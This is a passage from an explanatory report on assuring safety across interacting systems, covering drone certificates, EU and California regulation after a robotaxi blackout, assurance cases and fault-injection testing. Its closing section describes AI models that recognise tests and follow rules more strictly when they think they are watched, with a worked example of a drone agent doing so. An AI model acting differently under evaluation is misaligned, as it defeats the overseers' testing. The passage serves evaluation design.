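In the drone example, an engineer has to compare the contracts. Schneider and Trapp (2013), in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems*, propose that the systems do this themselves when they connect. Before a system enters service, safety engineers prepare a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, which lists several guarantees and the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands on the other system, and the rest are facts the system can check for itself. Once connected, the systems compare certificates and use the best guarantee whose conditions hold.

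A certificate for the base's drone might contain these entries.

| Guarantee | Demand on the other drone | What the base's drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 30 metres away, turning at 85 metres | Reports at most 1 second old | Wind below 40 kilometres an hour |
| Keeps 30 metres away, turning at 115 metres | Reports at most 3 seconds old | Wind below 40 kilometres an hour |
| Lands until the base confirms that the other drone has left | None | Landing site is clear |

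When the survey company changes its reporting interval, the base's drone moves from the first entry to the second. The last entry requires nothing from the other operator, so the drone has a safe option even if that operator refuses to cooperate.

Schneider and Trapp used the example of a tractor that takes commands from a baler made by another company. Later research projects applied the idea to lorry platoons and drones. These examples show that machines can evaluate such conditions once engineers have written them down, but not that competing companies would agree on the conditions or that a certificate would cover a situation its authors had not thought of.

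Both sides also have to mean the same thing by their terms. One company might count a report's age from the moment the drone measured its position, and another from the moment the radio sent it. If those moments are half a second apart, 7.5 metres of the separation are lost. A digital signature doesn't show that a certificate is true, because it can only prove who issued it.

Guarantees are much harder to state for AI components. The drone can use a clock to check the age of a report, but if a supplier promises that its vision model finds 98 percent of people in familiar conditions, the drone may be unable to check whether current conditions are familiar. A retrained model could also still meet the 98 percent figure but miss people who are crawling, even if a system relies on it to find them.

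Most guarantees about AI components are also probabilistic, and the chances of failure can add up. If the base relied on ten such components and wanted the chance of any failure to be below one in a million, without assuming that failures are independent, it would need 30 million failure-free trials of each component under the 3/n rule. It is more practical to attach the guarantee to a conventional part. The base could promise its neighbours that flight control will keep its drones 30 metres from other aircraft whatever the agent orders, without promising anything about the agent.

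### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and their providers must address attacks such as poisoned data and misleading inputs. But these duties apply to each AI system's provider separately. If both drones were subject to the article, their providers could each reasonably argue that they comply and still leave the gap in position reports.

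Article 25 comes closer to an interface contract because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This could help a company when its camera supplier changes the camera's software, but not when a neighbouring company changes how often it reports its position.

The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 15 mostly does not cover road vehicles and civil drones, which the AI Act leaves to their sectors' rules, and the Act exempts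 purely military systems entirely. If San Francisco were in the EU, Article 15 could apply directly to AI that runs the city's traffic signals or grid, but not to the robotaxis that depend on them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. One requirement concerns other systems, as manufacturers must minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services from other devices and networks. But the law concerns cybersecurity, so a company that decides to send fewer position reports would probably not break it. It also excludes most road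 vehicles, certified aircraft and products made only for defence.

US electricity law shows what it takes to regulate interactions. Reliability standards for the high-voltage grid were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. In 2005, Congress made them mandatory for all owners, operators and users of that grid, under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. A regional coordinator can now order a company to change its operations to protect the rest of the grid, and the company must comply unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. In effect, Congress gave the grid some of the central authority of a directed system of systems. That authority does not cover local distribution, traffic signals or robotaxis.

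### California after the blackout

The San Francisco blackout is a good test of whether regulators will deal with interactions, because the robotaxis did most of their harm by obstructing other people. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the cars' safety on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. San Francisco doesn't issue permits for either, so it has to ask the state agencies to act.

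In January 2026, the CPUC used a review of its robotaxi rules, opened in August 2025, to ask what had gone wrong. At a hearing, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the totals three weeks later.

Waymo argued that the blackout did not call for new rules in this proceeding because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already made changes to prevent a repeat. It also had incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. Waymo also opposed a response-time standard for passenger support, arguing that a fixed standard would impede innovation because staffing and response times vary as fleets grow and cars can handle more by themselves. It offered to describe its expected response times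 in its safety plan instead.

The argument about flexibility is weak against a required response time because the company can still decide how to meet it. The larger problem is that Waymo's changes mainly address the previous failure. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy San Francisco traffic and had to be towed. Better handling of dark signals would not have helped them.

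The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also for the city's police, fire and emergency departments, call for mandatory emergency plans for robotaxi companies. The companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, test them in joint exercises, and update them as their fleets or service areas grew. If a city asked, they would also have to tell it how many of their cars stop, where and for how long. The requirements would be stricter for larger fleets.

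The city's best evidence concerns Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. During the blackout, 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. In June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls lasting 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo then had six months to fix the hotline before the blackout, so it is poorly placed to argue that voluntary improvement is enough.

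SFMTA is more cautious in estimating the overall harm. It counted 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. But the city keeps its records to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and it could not fully separate their effects from those of the power cut. SFMTA argued that preparing for larger fleets and larger emergencies matters more than assigning blame.

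Outside critics want companies to prove they are ready before they expand. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Philip Koopman says regulators would be derelict if they did not require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue example supports this, because a small fleet's good record would not show that a large one is ready.

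So far, CPUC has not adopted such a requirement. In August 2026, CPUC (2026) approved a request Waymo filed in January. The approval lets Waymo expand across 18 counties and more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). San Francisco had told the regulator that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, so one of the best opportunities to demand an emergency plan has passed.

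CPUC adopted its latest decision 5–0 on 3 December 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* reports that the decision allows robotaxi service at airports in all of the regulator's programmes, makes more companies publish where and when their cars can operate, and clarifies how a suspended company gets its permit back. Neither this account nor the September draft, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), includes a rule on emergency readiness. Waymo has therefore largely got its way on the blackout for now, although the draft left the proceeding open.

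The September draft of the decision would require companies to publish the map, time of day, road types, weather and speed that define their operating domain. It does not mention working traffic signals or available remote workers, the two assumptions that failed in the blackout. Under the decision, a robotaxi company also needs an airport's consent to serve it, so the airport can refuse until it is satisfied with the arrangements. The fire department has no similar power to keep robotaxis off the streets if Waymo is slow to answer its hotline.

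California's legislature has gone further than the CPUC. Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777 has required robotaxi companies to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice device, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law also lets officials send a company the boundary of an emergency area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

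This is close to an interface contract, and the blackout shows why the deadline matters. SFMTA reports that the city sent its first "avoid the area" message for a fire in Chinatown at 5:32 pm. A Waymo car then blocked a fire unit on its way there, and at 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. But the law only requires the company to direct its cars, so a car stuck in traffic or waiting for a remote worker may receive the order and stay where it is.

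A second law, SB 1246, penalizes companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Engadget reports that companies must also provide local technicians to help with obstructions, tell local authorities where their cars are during system-wide failures, and report their response times. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that the DMV will set the required response times and that Waymo and Zoox have said they will comply. The law takes effect in July 2028, two and a half years after the blackout.

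SB 1246 does cover an interaction, because the penalty depends on what happens to the fire crew and not on how the car works. However, 30 minutes is a long time in a fire, and ten cars that each delayed a different crew for 20 minutes would apparently lead to no penalty. The law also does little to meet Koopman's demand for proof in advance, and a fine on a robotaxi company doesn't give anyone a reason to fit traffic signals with backup batteries.

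Regulators could require companies and cities to agree on a better interface before an emergency. Marketplace's *How do we keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025) describes a pilot in Seattle, where the city wants to connect 911 dispatch data directly to robotaxis so that they can route around closed streets. A contract for such a link would need to state how old the data may be, for the same reason as in the drone example. It would also need to cover periods without warnings, which could mean either that the streets are clear or that the link is down. The city could send a signal every 10 seconds even when there is nothing to report, and the companies could keep their cars off the main emergency routes whenever three signals in a row fail to arrive.

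## How can anyone show that the requirements are met?

Engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a system meets its requirements. Some of the best evidence comes from testing the parts together. An assurance case doesn't give certainty, and in a system of systems nobody holds all the evidence. If California did require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, the robotaxi company, the city and the fire department would each have only part of the evidence.

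### The parts of an assurance case

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "No drone flies beyond the fence." Evidence establishes a fact, as a month of flight logs might. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case why the base can learn anything about next month's flights from last month's. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure for AI.

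A good case also records doubts, which specialists call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes reasons to believe that a claim is false from reasons to distrust the support for it. If the claim is that drones stay inside the fence, a log that shows one outside is the first kind, and a faulty clock in the logging system is the second. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doubting that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind because the wind may be more violent higher up. The same doubt would apply to a base that measures wind from a short mast.

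A case that the system meets the requirement of at most one collision per million flight hours might look like this, using the same invented numbers as before.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A drone meets an obstacle in its path at most once every 10 hours | Counts from a year of patrols | A neighbour may put up cranes |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 obstacles | 3,000 trials without a miss | The supplier may have changed the model since |
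| **The radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles that the detector missed (would fail first)** | 300 staged flights in which the detector missed and the radar did not | Testers staged only the obstacles they had thought of |
| A drone that receives a warning stops in time | Braking tests at full speed in the strongest permitted wind | Worn motors may brake less well |

The argument multiplies the first three figures, 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, to get one collision per million hours.

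The claim about the radar would probably fail first. Suppose the testers staged only cables, but one in five of the detector's misses in real use is plastic netting, and the radar misses half of that netting too. The radar would then miss at least 10 percent of what the detector missed, ten times its 1 percent limit, and the base might not find out until there was a collision.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) depends on a similar step. Its swarm meets its safety target only if a monitor detects more than 99.91 percent of the relevant faults and fails independently of the mission computer. By the 3/n rule, showing that detection rate would take about 3,300 deliberately injected faults without a miss, and the paper leaves that testing for later. It also acknowledges that a shared power supply or clock line could make the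 monitor and the mission computer fail together.

### Trust in the guards or trust in the model

Bloomfield and Rushby would base a strong claim more on the independent defences around an AI component, which they call guards, than on the component itself. Testing alone is even less practical for airliners than for the drones' collision limit, because the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours, or about 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft makers can support a claim to meet that limit because engineers also examine the design and understand why it should work, but nobody understands a trained neural network that well.

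With this understanding, engineers can conclude much more from a test. If we know nothing else about a system that has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running another n hours. But if engineers are already 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, it will probably run another 10n hours. Suppose flight control keeps the drones inside the fence with ordinary software that engineers can review line by line. Ten drones fly 87,600 hours a year, so 8,760 hours of tests, about five weeks for the whole swarm, could support the claim for the first year. The first year's record would then help support the claim for the second. Without the review, five weeks of tests without a failure would give only an even chance of another five.

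Philip Koopman, the self-driving vehicle specialist quoted earlier, points out that this exposes the earliest users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider the risk tolerable if the initial confidence is justified.

A drone's guard can use a satellite receiver to check whether the drone has crossed the fence, but a robotaxi's guard needs AI to recognise pedestrians. If that guard relies on the same picture of the street as the rest of the car, it cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture.

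Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if necessary. Only the shutdown system has to support the strongest claim, and the others keep shutdowns rare. In a car, a second and different AI perception system could reduce the number of emergencies, with simple automatic braking as the last defence. But automatic braking would not have helped the fire crews in San Francisco, because the cars blocking them had already stopped.

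Other researchers try to build confidence in the model itself through careful training, controlled data and tests of what it can and cannot do, as in the AMLAS method described earlier. Lee and colleagues list the kinds of evidence available, including experiments, formal proofs, expert judgement, field data and studies of how the model works inside. Some cases also rely on comparison. If guards on foot miss 10 percent of test intruders and the drones miss 5 percent, the base can claim an improvement without claiming that 5 percent is safe. But nobody may ever have certified the guards' performance as good enough, which weakens the argument.

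Relying on guards assumes that engineers can state which conditions are dangerous, that the guard detects them in time, and that a safe response exists. Relying on the model instead assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model in service is the one they tested. The base needs both, because no simple rule defines a person in an image. It would do better to rest its strongest claims on flight control and the radar, and to use evidence about the models to argue that these guards will rarely have to act.

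### Why assured parts do not make an assured whole

The swarm could fail even if every part of the drone system had a sound assurance case, as the decoy by the east fence showed. Bloomfield and Rushby give a real example from 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar, a laser sensor, detected her soon afterwards. But the car kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, so its tracking software never correctly predicted her path. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether each sensor detected something in the road.

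Separate cases can also rest on the same mistaken assumption. The tool server and flight control might both check orders against one site map. If the surveyor marked a radio mast 20 metres from its true position, both checks would approve a route that runs into the mast. Reviewers who read each case separately would see two independent safeguards, though both rely on the same surveyor's work.

Approval can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues note that AI applications often depend on models that another company maintains and can change without the owner's agreement, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it assured. If the agent's host, the vision supplier, the camera maker and the autopilot supplier each release an update every month, the base receives 48 changes a year. Running a 30-day trial for each change, one after another, would take almost four years.

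### Modular and continuously updated cases

In a modular assurance case, each supplier argues that its own part meets its requirements and states its assumptions, as in an interface contract. The base then writes a shorter case about how the parts fit together. When the camera maker changes its software, engineers need to review only the modules that rely on the camera, provided someone recorded those dependencies correctly.

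Gohar and colleagues see this approach emerging for small drones, with separate certificates for the type of drone, the pilot and the flying conditions. An operator could reuse the drone's certificate with another pilot. To keep old doubts from being lost, they propose recording each doubt on a card, along with who raised it, which version of the system it concerns, how engineers dealt with it and what should reopen it. The card for the wind claim might read "Reopen if the drones fly above 60 metres."

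A continuously updated case links its claims to measurements from service, called safety performance indicators. For the base, a useful indicator would be how often the radar brakes for an obstacle that the detector missed. If a drone meets an obstacle every 10 hours and the detector misses 1 in 1,000, this should happen about nine times a year. At that rate, four or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 12 years, so four in a month should reopen the case. The indicator cannot count obstacles that both the detector and the radar miss, so it would not reveal the problem with the netting.

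There is still little evidence for these proposals. Gohar and colleagues worked through two example systems and left user studies for later. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a government system that evaluates tenders, which has one owner and no physical machinery. Neither exercise was designed to show whether updating the case reveals a dangerous change sooner than an annual review would.

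Commercial aviation has used a related practice for much longer. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime. A city's robotaxis, signals and fire crews have no common regulator with these powers.

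### Testing the parts together

Engineers can use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real equipment to a simulated world. The drone's actual flight computer would receive simulated sensor readings and send commands to simulated motors, so a mistake would not destroy a drone. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to help generate such tests for self-driving software. In three driving scenarios, it flipped bits in the data of the perception, planning and control stages. Control faults did the most harm and perception faults the least, probably because no later stage can correct a bad steering command. Perception errors could still matter more in practice, because a vision model's ordinary mistakes may be far more common than flipped bits.

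Inserting faults on purpose is also useful when a supplier keeps its model secret. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered what a simulated car's perception system reported without changing the system. They ran 18,356 crossings of a junction without signals, about half of them with false reports. Missed vehicles, phantom objects, blind areas, delays and errors in direction all raised the odds of a collision. One kind of position error brought cars closer together but caused no statistically significant rise in collisions. Testers who counted only crashes would have missed this loss of safety margin. The base could similarly delete 1 in 50 of the vision model's detections and watch what the agent does.

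Random testing spends much of its time on easy situations. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a method that looks for near misses in a driving simulator and then tries small variations on each one. It found about 2.3 times as many failures as random testing and was about 2.5 times as fast. A search aimed at failures cannot show how often they happen in ordinary use, so the base would still need random trials to measure its error rates.

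Simulation leaves out much of the real world, so some tests have to take place in flight. SERC (2025) describes live trials of drones controlled by a language model, in which a separate safety monitor predicted and prevented violations such as leaving a permitted area. Such trials can show that a monitor works but give little idea of how often it fails.

Tests of the whole system also have to include the staff. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) observes that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, and that evaluators generally don't test effectively whether the person will do so. Evaluators also can't infer how a team will perform by testing the person and the AI separately. In the simulated minefield study described earlier, teams of people and AI often performed in ways that SERC calls unpredictable, and their results did not simply fall between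 those of the person alone and the AI alone.

The base could slip 30 bad orders into ordinary shifts over several weeks, with the tool server set to block any that the operator approves. If the operator rejected all 30, the base could claim with 95 percent confidence that the operator misses at most 1 in 10 bad orders. The operator must not know which shifts include the test, because almost anyone who knew would read the orders more carefully.

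### Failures that ordinary tests missed

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested a real search-and-rescue drone system for failures that occur when control passes between its mission software, its autopilot and a pilot with a handheld controller. In each simulated flight, a program waited until the drone was in a particular state, such as taking off or hovering, and then sent a command after a random delay, for example "give the pilot control." Some flights included wind, poor satellite reception or compass interference. The researchers used a decision tree to determine whether the drone had responded correctly.

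They ran 11,160 flights, which took 248 hours. Of these, 77 failed, fewer than 1 in 100. There were 11 kinds of failure, which the system's lead architect examined. Seven were real failures in how the drone changed modes, one was a fault in the autopilot's code, and three were errors in the decision tree.

In one of the seven, the drone did not respond to a pilot who tried to take over during take-off. The command failed in every repeat run when it came within the first second, in 65 percent of runs when it came between 1 and 5 seconds, and in none after that. The autopilot begins a take-off in one mode and then switches to another. The team had not known that it reliably accepted the pilot's command only after the switch.

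Its developers had used automated tests of individual pieces of code, thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, but in 18 months they had found only one of the seven failures. Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the seven on a real drone, and four recurred. One made the drone switch rapidly between landing and flying its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur involved the drone's virtual boundary, which the simulator probably modelled badly.

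The study covers a single system, and the same research group built both the system and the test. The failures came from the rules for changing modes, not from a learned model, so a better vision model would not have prevented them. This makes the result more useful to the base, which has the same three layers of control. In one failure, a hovering drone received an order to land, started to descend, and then flew on to its next waypoint. The "land all" button proposed earlier relies on the same kind of order, so the base should test it in every flight mode as well as with the console locked.

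### Cases that confirm what their authors hope

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias a natural concern. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they tend to see the case only occasionally and mostly near the end. The paper recommends looking for doubts throughout and writing a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. At the base, someone who did not write the original case could argue that the drones will have more than one collision per million hours, and would probably start with the radar.

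Published cases suggest that authors often neglect doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched 20 years of papers and frequently found partial cases that mentioned no doubts. The search yielded six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on drones. The omissions make the published cases hard to check, but they don't prove bias, since a short paper may leave doubts out to save space.

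Requiring a list of doubts would not be enough either. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records let a company game an audit and create false confidence. A supplier could list 40 minor doubts, resolve them all, and leave out the one about netting. A reviewer should therefore ask who looked for doubts, what they tried, and why they dismissed any they found.

Reviewers also need some independence. The US aviation regulator lets some industry engineers act on its behalf because they know the products best. Bloomfield and Rushby think this has mostly worked well, but they cite the scandal over MCAS, the flight control software on the 737 MAX, as proof that manufacturers can gain too much influence over these reviewers.

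### Models that recognise tests

General-purpose models raise a different problem because their behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Lee and colleagues note that it varies with the prompt and that some unexpected behaviour appears only in tests that resemble real use. Some models can recognise that they are being tested. The drone agent might infer this from the base's invented name, or from an intruder appearing every five minutes, and follow its rules more strictly than it would on an ordinary night.

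A clean test record then means much less. Suppose that on real patrols the agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 situations that tempt it to, but that it recognises 80 percent of staged situations as tests and never breaks a rule in those. In 300 staged tests, there are only about 60 in which it might break a rule, so it has a 55 percent chance of passing them all. If it recognised none of them, its chance would be about 5 percent.

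It is unclear how large this effect would be for an agent that directs drones. The base could make its tests harder to recognise by replaying recorded nights with one detail changed. It could also compare rejection rates in tests and on patrol. If the tool server rejects 1 order in 10,000 during tests but 1 in 500 on patrol, the tests do not represent the patrols, whatever the reason.

The direct tests of the tool server described earlier largely avoid this problem, because ordinary software can recognise a test only if it has been programmed to do so.
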